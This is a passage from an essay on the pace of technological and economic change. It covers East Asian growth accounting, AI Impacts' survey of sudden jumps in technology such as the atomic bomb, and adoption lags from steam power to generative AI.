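| Taiwan, 1966–90, excluding farming | 9.6 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 2.4 |

In South Korea, labour received 68% of income and capital 32%. Labour therefore contributed about 4.4 percentage points of the growth (0.68 × 6.4), capital another 4.4 (0.32 × 13.7), and productivity the remaining 1.6. Young concluded that this productivity growth was respectable but not unusual, since some countries in Latin America and the West had matched it over similar periods.

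Paul Krugman (1994), in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, brought this work to a wide audience by comparing East Asia with the Soviet Union. He argued, according to The Irish Times' *Fading smiles on the faces of the tigers*, that Singapore's success came from "perspiration rather than inspiration". A country can send more of its people to work or school, and raise investment from a tenth of output to two-fifths, but it can't repeat those increases indefinitely.

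The Wilson Quarterly's *The Not-So-Miraculous 'Asian Miracle'* reports that World Bank economists credited productivity with a third of the growth in the region's most successful economies. Yasuba (2001), in *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle*, argued that the figures, properly interpreted, did not show low productivity growth. Crafts (1999), in *East Asian Growth Before and After the Crisis*, was closer to Krugman and found productivity growth "somewhat disappointing" compared with the unusually fast growth of capital and labour.

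Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia*, checked the results in a different way. If an economy gets more output from the same inputs, somebody must receive the extra income, either as wages or as returns on capital. Productivity growth can therefore be worked out from prices:

*productivity growth = (capital's share × growth of the return on capital) + (labour's share × growth of wages)*

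In Singapore, the capital stock appeared to have grown so fast that the return on capital should have fallen. Hsieh found that the return had stayed constant, which implied that annual productivity growth was more than two percentage points higher than the usual method indicated. For Taiwan, the difference was one percentage point. For South Korea and Hong Kong, the two methods gave similar results.

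The dispute matters a lot for Singapore but makes little difference to South Korea, where increases in capital and labour account for about five-sixths of the growth on either method. Crafts's figures for Britain between 1800 and 1830 show a proportion close to that. South Korea seems to have grown from much the same mixture of sources as early industrial Britain, but about six times as fast.

Foreign designs were still important. Without them, South Korea could have used its savings only to build more of what it already had, and the returns would soon have fallen. Growth accounting misses this joint effect of techniques and investment, which Allen found to be large in Britain. Park and Lau (2015) describe two camps, one crediting the absorption of foreign technology and the other the accumulation of capital. The two causes are hard to separate in a case like Pohang, because the imported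 technology came in the form of a steelworks, which was also a capital investment.

### The Chinese figures

China's productivity growth is harder to establish because estimates depend on which output figures are used. Older versions of the Penn World Table used estimates by the economist Harry Wu, who calculated industrial growth from physical quantities such as tonnes of coal and assumed that output per worker did not rise in some services. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre announced in *Penn World Table version 11.0 is published* (2025) that the database had switched to the official figures.

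China's total factor productivity shrank between 2009 and 2019 on the old figures but grew by 2.3% a year on the new ones, the sixth-fastest rate in the world, according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping's focus on total factor productivity reshapes China economy*. The estimates of capital and labour had hardly changed. BBVA Research (2026) finds that productivity growth still slows on the new figures, but much less sharply.

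In both versions, China's growth sped up while the share of output it invested stayed about the same. China was already investing 29–36% of its output in the 1970s, when the economy grew by about 6% a year on the newer figures. In the 1990s it invested about the same share and grew by about 10% a year. The difference, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Economic Rise*, was that from 1979 China opened itself to foreign trade and investment and introduced market reforms. High investment evidently produced much more growth once firms could buy foreign technology and had a reason to use it well. Workers leaving the farms presumably helped too.

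### Industrialisation by force

The Soviet Union had copied foreign factories a generation earlier, under a government that could set the share of national output that went to investment almost as high as it liked. American engineers helped to plan the steelworks at Magnitogorsk, which was modelled on one in Gary, Indiana. Soviet steel output rose from 4.3 million tonnes in 1928 to 17.7 million in 1937, doubling about every four and a half years.

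Workers' need for food had limited how much Britain could reinvest. Stalin's government overrode that limit by forcing peasants onto collective farms and seizing their grain. It used the grain to feed the cities, and exported about five million tonnes of it in 1931 to help pay for foreign machinery. The famine that followed in 1932 and 1933 killed at least five million people, many of them in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. By the end of the decade the labour camps held more than a million prisoners, who dug canals and mines.

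China tried something similar in the Great Leap Forward. The government forced the investment share up from 22% in 1957 to 41% in 1959. Peasants left the harvest to make iron in backyard furnaces, and much of the metal was useless. Despite this investment, output fell by 16% between 1959 and 1961, and tens of millions of people died in the famine.

### Slowing down near the frontier

Growth in all three countries slowed as they ran out of things to copy, although that was not the only cause. Japan's growth fell from 9% a year before 1973 to 3.5% over the next ten years. Oil prices rose sharply at the same time, but growth did not return to its old rate when they fell in the 1980s. China grew by 4.7% a year between 2019 and 2023, a period that includes the pandemic, while still investing more than 40% of its output. The World Bank says China's reliance on investment and exported manufactures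 "has largely reached its limits".

South Korea allows a cleaner comparison because it invested about a third of its output in both the mid-1980s and the 2010s. Its economy grew by nearly 11% a year between 1984 and 1987, but by only 3% a year between 2013 and 2019. Growth slowed partly because the capital stock rose from about three years' output in 1985 to nearly five in 2019. Investing a third of output therefore added 11% to the stock in 1985 but only 7% in 2019, before subtracting depreciation. By 2019, more of the investment also went on replacing old equipment, and fewer farm workers were left to move into factories.

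Krugman was therefore right that growth would slow, but his comparison with the Soviet Union was too gloomy. South Korea's output has more than tripled since the article appeared, and its companies now lead the world in some kinds of memory chip.

This record partly supports Drexler's idea of design-ahead. Countries that started with good designs industrialised in decades instead of generations. But those designs came from factories that had been running for years, and the people who ran them could explain what went wrong. Designs for molecular machines would have been tested only in simulations, so building the first nanotechnology factory might be more like POSCO's fifteen-year struggle with a new process than the 39-month project at Pohang.

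Having good designs also didn't remove the other limits on growth. Even in 1996, South Korea consumed half of its output and invested the other half, and its new factories still needed workers. Its capital stock took about seven years to double, although nearly every design was already available. In Binder's automated economy, the capital stock doubles in little more than a year.

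## Sudden jumps in performance: nuclear weapons and other cases

South Korea took decades to multiply its factories, even though it could copy foreign designs. A single device can improve much faster. Katja Grace notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as strong as the same weight of TNT. Five years later, the best explosive was 4,500 times as strong as the same weight of TNT.

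Grace and others at AI Impacts spent several years looking for similar jumps, to learn how common they are.

### Turning a jump into years

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions. They asked friends and readers, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. They then looked for good data on measures that a new technology might have improved, leaving out any that were too contrived, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas. (Grace's introduction to the results says 37, but the summary says 38.)

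For each new record, they calculated the earlier rate of progress as the average rate between an early point in the trend and the last point before the record. They assumed that progress was linear or exponential unless it very clearly was neither. After two jumps in a row, they treated the faster pace as a new trend.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a good example of a sudden jump. The first, found in 1911, worked at up to 4.15 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record temperature was 35 kelvin, and in 1987 it jumped to 93.

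*earlier rate = (35 − 4.15) ÷ 75 years = 0.41 kelvin a year*

*size of the jump = (93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 = about 141 years of progress*

It took one year, so it came 140 years early.

The latest version of the results, which AI Impacts (2015) last updated in March 2021, lists 63 events that put some measure at least ten years ahead of its trend. Ten of them were worth more than a century and, in a researcher's judgement, clearly broke an established trend. The other 53 were smaller or less certain. These are the ten:

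| Event | Measure | Change | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 to 62.5 metres | 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | about fivefold | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 14 to 455 knots | 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 455 to 35,000 knots | 1,300 |
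| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude | 17 to 42 kilometres | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 26 to 106 knots | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 564 to 1,067 metres | 132 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | 1.85 to 4,500 times TNT | 6,800 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 288 to 10,000 knots | 500 |
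| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 35 to 93 kelvin | 140 |

The largest estimates of how many years of progress a jump represents are very sensitive to the choice of curve. Explosives improved from half the strength of TNT in about AD 800 to 1.85 times its strength in 1942, doubling roughly every 600 years. The atomic bomb added just over eleven doublings, or about 6,800 years of progress at that rate. On a straight line through the same two points, the bomb came 3.8 million years early. The jump was huge on either curve, but the exact number of years means little.

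### From fission to the bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence of nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The United States tested a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, a little over six and a half years later.

The jump was so large because nuclear reactions release millions of times more energy than chemical ones. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki, weighed about 4.7 tonnes and contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Only about one kilogram of the plutonium underwent fission, releasing as much energy as about 21,000 tons of TNT.

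Physicists also realised late that a nuclear bomb was possible. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that people discovered how to make the bomb only after it was worth building. If they had understood fission in 1900, governments might have spent decades working on it, and explosives might have improved in smaller steps.

Most of the work after 1942 was industrial. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, and it is chemically almost identical to the rest. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Manhattan Project built huge plants to separate the two by three methods, because nobody knew which would work best. The project borrowed some 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury for one plant's magnets because copper was scarce. At Hanford in Washington State, reactors turned ordinary uranium into plutonium. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak.

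The Manhattan Project cost roughly $20–26 billion in 2014 dollars, and about 90% of that went on building factories and producing fissile material, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. So even the most famous case of sudden invention was largely a construction project. A brilliant AI physicist in 1942 might have picked the best uranium separation method at once, but would still have had to wait for the plants to be built.

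Most new devices start out barely useful, and engineers improve them by trial and error. The Manhattan Project couldn't work this way because it had too little uranium and plutonium to use on crude prototypes. The Americans dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having tested the complete design. The shortage of material made the jump in performance look sharper, since the first bombs had to be usable weapons.

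### Stronger but not cheaper

Weight matters a great deal to a bomber crew, but a government also cares about cost. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates the cost of explosive energy as follows:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,400 |
| Atomic bombs to mid-1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to mid-1946, including the whole project | $111,000 |
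| Nuclear weapons that the US planned in 2013 | $400 |

These figures are rough. The cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that the bomb had cost about $25 million. The figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out casings and fuses, so they understate the cost of ordinary bombs. Still, the first atomic bombs were clearly not thousands of times cheaper.

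Energy is a poor measure of damage too. The radius of a blast grows only with the cube root of its energy, so a bomb that is a thousand times as powerful flattens about a hundred times the area. By this rule, Fat Man's blast could flatten about as much ground as 760 one-ton bombs spread evenly. Per tonne carried, it was therefore about 160 times as destructive as TNT, a large advantage but much smaller than 4,500. (Fire and radiation added to the damage.)

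*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares the cost per death of nuclear weapons and firebombing. American firebombs had killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project, the nuclear bombs made during the war cost roughly as much per death as firebombing. By 1950, when the US had more than a hundred nuclear weapons, they cost about a tenth as much. This reduction took about five years of production, although explosive power per kilogram had jumped within weeks.

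### A four-year monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the American test. The CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of Fat Man. Ord (2022), a study of the bomb's development, describes Soviet spying on the American and British programmes as a dramatic success. Like the Koreans at Pohang, Soviet engineers could borrow a design that already worked, but they had to build their own reactors. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and China in 1964.

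The US monopoly on nuclear weapons gave it less power than the bomb's strength might suggest. Japan surrendered within days of the second attack, though the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it. But the US had made only nine bombs by the end of its Pacific tests in the summer of 1946, and had used five of them. During the monopoly, the Soviet Union kept control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

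American nuclear weapons kept improving. Grace estimates that the best ones in 1960 were five million times as powerful as TNT per kilogram, which implies that their strength per kilogram doubled about every 18 months after 1945. But the American lead did not last, and the Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the US.

People who worry about one group outgrowing the rest of the world can fairly object that bombs can't be used to make more bombs. The atomic monopoly is therefore better evidence about a sudden invention than about a sudden change in production.

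Grace makes a related point about Yudkowsky's analogy between nuclear physics and AI. Yudkowsky meant the moment when a pile of uranium becomes large enough to sustain a chain reaction and quickly goes from almost inert to extremely reactive. This would be a closer analogy for self-improving AI or self-copying factories, but the record of explosive strength does not test it. AI Impacts thinks the jump in strength came mainly from the energy in atomic nuclei rather than from the chain reaction's threshold.

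### A cable, a ship and a ceramic

The first transatlantic telegraph cable opened in August 1858 and failed within about a month. One message of 98 words took 16 hours to send. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) calculates that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. For a short message, though, the cable was two thousand years ahead of the previous trend in speed.

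Eight years passed before another cable worked, mostly for lack of support, though the businessman Cyrus Field kept raising money and forming new companies. The 1866 cable was reliable and much faster. Cotton merchants in New York could learn Liverpool prices within about a day instead of waiting for a steamer. Few other people could afford it, since the shortest message cost £20 at first, several months' wages for many workers. Measured more broadly, by how much information people could send and how far, telecommunications improved smoothly from 1840 to 2015.

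The ship that laid the second cable, the *Great Eastern*, was also one of the ten jumps. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but needed no new scientific discovery. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a ship that size would be a good idea, and he could build it with iron plates and steam engines. He intended it to carry passengers to Asia, but there were never enough of them. It ran at a loss for years with its holds partly empty, and the owners sold it in 1864. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

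The size of the jump again depends on the trend it is measured against. If civilian ships were growing along the same steepening curve as the Royal Navy's warships, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend instead of 400.

The 1987 superconductor came from a scientific surprise. Physicists had a successful theory of superconductivity that seemed to rule it out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers at IBM in Zurich found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. Others quickly tried similar materials and in 1987 reached a new record of 93 kelvin. This mattered in practice because the material could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin and is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors had needed.

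AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* finds that progress then sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. The second figure is an average that obscures a long pause, because it runs to 2015 and includes a material that superconducts only under enormous pressure. At ordinary pressure, the record rose to about 133 kelvin by 1993 and stayed there for more than thirty years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, which announces a new record.

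The ceramics have also come into use slowly. They are brittle and hard to make into long wires, so most hospital scanners still use older metal superconductors cooled with helium. Manufacturers have learned to coat metal tape with a thin layer of ceramic, and some companies now use this tape in magnets for experimental fusion reactors.

### Smooth progress that looks sudden

Some of the ten jumps happened when a technology that had been improving steadily became able to do the task being measured. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But aeroplanes didn't have the range until 1919. By then they were four times as fast as liners, so sixteen years of gradual progress in flying raised the record for crossing the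 ocean all at once.

The intercontinental missile was an even clearer case. It gains almost all its speed at the start of its flight, so to coast across the Atlantic it must travel at around 7,000 knots or more. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone comparing the trends for rockets and aircraft could have predicted this.

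Self-copying factories might cross a similar threshold once they no longer need imported parts. Forecasters would get more warning by tracking what share of its parts a factory can make itself than by tracking the growth rate.

### Do the cases show how common jumps are?

AI Impacts found a large, clear jump in 32% of the trends it studied. It chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it calls its results a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are across all technologies.

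*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid selecting for jumps by starting with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled for other purposes. Its author judged that 19 of them had a jump, 12 of which were big, while 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. The author guesses that about a third of the big jumps, or four of the 50 technologies, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. An AI Impacts researcher replied that eight of the technologies were also on AI Impacts' list, and that its investigation had confirmed jumps in three of them. This supports the guess, but eight is a very small sample. A better estimate of the share of technologies with a large, clear jump is therefore perhaps one in ten.

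Whether a trend shows sudden jumps depends at least as much on what is measured as on the technology. In the AI Impacts study, 16 trends tracked product features, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, and averaged 4.6 jumps each. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Six trends measured roughly what a product was for, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and none of them had a jump equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate.

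AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress is smooth in whatever people care about most because they search hardest for improvements there and usually find plenty of small ones. But the size of a ship or the range of a gun can jump because somebody finally decides to pay for it. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 42 kilometres into the air, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and Germany used it mainly to frighten Parisians.

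This also means that few of the measures track economic importance. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because an earlier drug already worked, though it was much more unpleasant to take. Eli Whitney's cotton gin probably brought 10 to 25 years of progress at once in how much cotton a worker could clean, but American cotton production was already growing just as fast before it. AI Impacts does not count the printing press among its ten clear jumps because the data on books are sparse and noisy. The 50-technology study argues that leaving out the printing press shows the test is too strict.

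One critic in the comments on that study considers the distinction nearly useless, arguing that with enough hindsight almost anything looks continuous on some graph, and that what matters is whether other people had time to react. For example, progress in large ships did not look gradual to the Aztecs. The criticism is fair as a point about who will be caught by surprise. AI Impacts replies that finding smooth measures is useful because people who watch them can avoid being surprised.

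AI Impacts has also changed its view of how common jumps are. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written before the final count, calls the base rate "extremely low" and finds no convincing reason to expect AI to be different. For example, it answers the argument about copying software by saying that new software usually replaces slightly worse software that people have already copied everywhere, so copying can spread a sudden advance but doesn't create one. It also argues that feedback loops are common and rarely become fast enough to dominate. The argument about feedback loops looks weaker now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

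After counting the jumps, Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though "still not that common". The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any year, and such jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. They also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump.

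### AI benchmarks

AI Impacts found no jump of ten years' progress or more in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found no such jump in image labelling in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a contest and set off the modern boom in AI, but it had only two years of earlier contest results for comparison.

For 2025 and 2026, the most useful trend is probably METR's time horizon. It is the length of the tasks that an AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Between 2019 and early 2025 it doubled about every seven months, and *My AI Opinions* describes the growth as still exponential. This progress is extremely fast, but it isn't a jump in AI Impacts' sense.

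An advance in AI could hardly count as a sudden jump if it must equal ten years of progress. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles about every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, so an AI that could do one-hour tasks would have to leap to tasks that take a person about seventy years of full-time work. Measuring jumps in years of progress works well for bridges, which improve slowly, but it makes even a startling advance in AI look like part of the trend.

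Other benchmarks can jump more easily, and one did in December 2024. On a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, OpenAI's general-purpose models had gone from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Its new o3 model then scored 76%, which by AI Impacts' method was about 56 years ahead of the earlier trend. Counting o1-preview, an OpenAI model that had scored about 18% three months before, cuts the jump to about 14 years. Contestants had also built programs specially for these puzzles, which had already reached about 55% on a similar set. Compared with the best program of any kind, o3 was less than three years early.

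The evidence since then suggests faster progress rather than a single leap. METR found that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. But a year at double the pace adds only one extra year of progress at the old rate, far short of the ten that AI Impacts requires.

The 2026 results in mathematics are harder to classify. The number of Millennium Prize problems solved by AI went from zero to one, but AI Impacts excludes such cases because every count has to rise from zero at some point. It argues that an important new ability should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people were already improving. In mathematics, that might be the number of long-standing problems that people and machines together solve each year. The hundreds of important results that Patel counts would probably stand out on that measure.

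## How long new technologies take to be adopted

Many inventions come into use as slowly as the ceramic superconductors did. A technology's adoption lag is the time between its first practical use and its widespread use. This lag can easily be longer than the time it took to invent the technology, and the economy gains little from it until the lag ends.

### Steam

In 1830, sixty-one years after James Watt's patent, Britain's steam engines still supplied no more power than its water wheels. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives these figures:

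| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 |

(The costs are for a Lancashire textile mill, except that the first is for an older type of engine at a mine. The last cost is for 1910.)

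Steam power doubled about every 14 years up to 1830, more slowly than the cotton industry was growing. In 1830, engines still made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.01 percentage points to yearly growth in labour productivity from 1760 to 1800 and 0.02 points from 1800 to 1830. At the second rate, steam made British workers about 0.6% more productive over thirty years. Steam's contribution rose to 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850 and 0.38 between 1850 and 1870, and railways accounted for most of both figures.

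Steam power cost as much in 1830 as in 1800, so mill owners beside a good river had no reason to rush to adopt it. Engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour. Watt's burned 12.5 pounds, and the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5. (Crafts gives these as yearly figures, which must be an error.) High-pressure engines needed better boilers, and textile mills had no economical one until the early 1840s. In the United States, steam didn't become cheaper than water power in most places until the 1850s.

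These estimates leave out any benefits that steam brought to other technologies. These were probably few before 1850, because inventors had developed all the major textile machines for other sources of power. Later engines ran more steadily and made large factories easier to operate, so counting these benefits would probably make steam's estimated effect larger but no earlier. The published version of the paper, Crafts (2004), puts steam's peak effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

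Computers raised productivity growth much sooner. By the same method, they added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, when economists were complaining that the effect of computers didn't show up in the productivity statistics. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much from computers.

### Electric motors on steam-age shafts

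In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how all the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were working. If a shaft broke, all the machines in a room stopped.

When electric motors arrived in the 1880s, most factory owners put one where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. In 1895, a motor in the basement of a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. The motor let the mill get its power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed the same.

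Engineers next divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually they gave every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of in rows under a shaft, and stop one without stopping the rest. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories, because they no longer had to stack floors around a central engine.

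Steam engines provided about 80% of the power for factory machinery in 1900. By 1929, electric motors provided 78%, about 45 years after a factory first used one. *Computer and Dynamo*, by the economic historian Paul David, made this delay the standard comparison for computers. In a passage reprinted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David blames much of the delay on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". A steam-driven factory built in 1895 might have decades of use left, and its owner had to abandon much of it to get the full benefit of electricity. Fast-growing industries electrified sooner because they were building new factories anyway.

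The productivity gains were large once they came. On the index Devine uses, output per hour in American manufacturing grew by about 1.6% a year from 1879 to 1919 and by 5.6% a year in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital halved over the first period, then rose by half in the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes this surge to a new kind of factory built around electricity, which saved on equipment as well as labour. Electricity was not the only cause, because firms were also adopting assembly lines and other new methods of management, though giving machines their own motors made those easier to introduce.

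History News Network points out that in 1900, nearly twenty years after the first generating stations opened, there was little evidence that electricity had made business more efficient. Weak productivity figures in a technology's early years are therefore a poor guide to its eventual effect.

### Delays across two centuries

Steam and electricity might be unusually slow cases. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. It measures the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country, which is narrower than the adoption lag.

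Arrival dates were inferred from the shape of each country's growth curve. Use of a new technology usually grows steeply at first and then levels off, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started late. For steamships and motor ships, which are dated to 1788, the estimated arrival dates are 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

Comin and Hobijn (2010) found that technologies were adopted an average of 45 years after their invention, compared with 47 in an earlier version of the paper. The delay was 4.3 years shorter on average for technologies invented ten years later. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. However, in nearly a third of cases their method dated a technology's arrival to more than ten years before its invention, and they discarded those results.

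Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this kind of analysis to 31 technologies and found an average delay of 41 years. Some of their results are:

| Technology | Invented | Average delay before arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
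| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The last few rows exaggerate the trend. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country could show a delay of more than 14 years, and the average leaves out countries without usable estimates. The start of a series can also distort the results. For tractors, dated to 1892, the median delay and the 99th percentile are both 69 years. This puts adoption in 1961, probably because the records for many countries begin then. But the result for personal computers looks sound, since 99% of the estimates are 19 years or less and the data could have shown longer delays.

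Arrival is also only the start. Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, separate when a technology reaches a country from how much people there use it. On Fink and colleagues' figures, developing countries use the average technology about half as intensively as rich ones. Mobile networks are an exception, and 4G coverage is higher in developing countries than the model would predict from rich countries' experience. Many of those countries had few landlines to replace. (Coverage counts people who live within reach of a signal, though, whether or not they own a phone.)

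### A dye that went into the same vats

Madder is a plant whose roots yield a red dye. Its growers lost their market within about fifteen years of the first practical substitute.

In 1868 the German chemists Carl Graebe and Carl Liebermann made alizarin, the main colouring matter in madder, from anthracene, a substance in coal tar. Their method used bromine and wouldn't work on a large scale. In 1869 they and a colleague, Heinrich Caro, found a better method using sulphuric acid, and William Perkin in England found it independently.

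Decades later, Perkin recalled in *Hofmann Memorial Lecture* that cloth printers could apply the new red dye with the processes they already used for madder. Some dyers had trouble at first because the early product also contained a second dye. But customers already had a red dye and wouldn't pay extra for a new one, so its adoption depended on price.

The price of alizarin depended on anthracene, which nobody was selling. Tar distillers had no use for it, and many had never heard of it. Perkin's brother visited nearly every tar works in the country, showed the distillers how to separate it, and promised to buy all they could make. Some of what they sent was barely thicker than pea soup. Perkin's company made about 40 tons of alizarin paste in 1870 and more than 400 in 1873.

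The world had been growing about 70,000 tons of madder a year, worth £3.15 million, according to a lecture reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Alizarine Industry*. By the time of the lecture, shortly before the patents on synthetic alizarin expired in 1883, farmers no longer grew madder for dye. The lecturer thought the makers of synthetic alizarin could halve their price and still earn a handsome profit. They had faced little competition because Perkin's company and the German firm BASF had divided the market between them, as the historian Peter Reed explains. So the synthetic dye replaced madder without having to sell near cost.

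### Horses and tractors

American farmers took about fifty years to replace their horses. These are approximate numbers for US farms:

| Year | Tractors | Horses and mules |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 1,000 | 24 million |
| 1920 | 246,000 | 25 million |
| 1930 | 920,000 | 19 million |
| 1940 | 1.6 million | 14 million |
| 1950 | 3.4 million | 8 million |
| 1960 | 4.7 million | 3 million |

*Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), by the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri, models farmers who aren't held back by habit, ignorance or lack of credit and simply choose whatever is most profitable. The model reproduces the slow spread of tractors quite well. Tractors kept getting better, so early ones were often not worth buying. More importantly, farm wages didn't rise much until the 1940s. Horses need more human labour than tractors do, but farmers could afford to keep them while that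 labour was cheap.

Early tractors could plough, but most couldn't weed between rows of growing maize or cotton without crushing the plants. A farmer who needed horses for that one job had to feed them all year, so he had much less reason to buy a tractor. International Harvester's Farmall, which went on sale in 1924, could both plough and weed between rows. In the 1930s, rubber tyres made tractors faster and reduced their fuel use.

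### What makes adoption fast

The histories of alizarin and electric motors suggest that people adopt a new technology quickly when they can use it just as they used the old one, and slowly when they have to reorganise their work, though there are important exceptions.

A steam engine could turn the same mill shaft as a water wheel, so it fitted the old use about as well as alizarin did, but steam took more than sixty years to catch up with water power because it wasn't cheaper. Solar panels feed electricity into the same wires as coal plants, but for decades their power cost far too much. Costs also largely explain the tractor's slow adoption, if Manuelli and Seshadri are right.

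Railways spread quickly even though they needed new track, stations, signals and timetables, and could use very little of the old transport system. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, and by 1855 railway capital was equal to 30% of the country's annual output. New companies built the railways, so nobody had to wait for canal owners to adapt. Mobile networks spread quickly in poor countries for a similar reason.

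As a rule, adoption is fast once a new technology is clearly cheaper or better, unless its users have to scrap or redesign something that still works. Newcomers have less to scrap, so they can adopt faster. The quickest changes to adopt aren't necessarily the most important, however. Factories could easily attach an electric motor to their existing drive shafts, but doing so improved little. Most of electricity's benefit came from redesigning the factories, which was slow.

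### AI so far

A chatbot is about as easy to adopt as a technology can be, because anyone with a phone can type a question into it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 100 million weekly users a year later. It reported more than 800 million in October 2025, a doubling about every eight months, and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Growth was much slower in that last period, as one would expect when a large part of the world's online population already uses ChatGPT.

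The number of people who use generative AI doesn't show how much they use it. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed working-age Americans since 2024. In August 2025, about 55% said they used generative AI, up from 45% a year earlier. By comparison, only about 20% had used a personal computer three years after the IBM PC came out. People spent 5.7% of their work hours using generative AI, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. If that growth continued, the share would double about every 19 months. Gallup reported that at the end of 2025, roughly half of American employees never used AI in their jobs.

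Bick and colleagues used workers' own reports of time saved to estimate that generative AI might have raised US labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. That is a little under half a percentage point a year, slightly more than Crafts attributes to steam at its peak. But people may misjudge how much time they save, and an employee who finishes early doesn't necessarily produce more. The weak productivity figures for 2025 that Frey cites are hard to reconcile with so large an effect, unless something else was holding productivity back.

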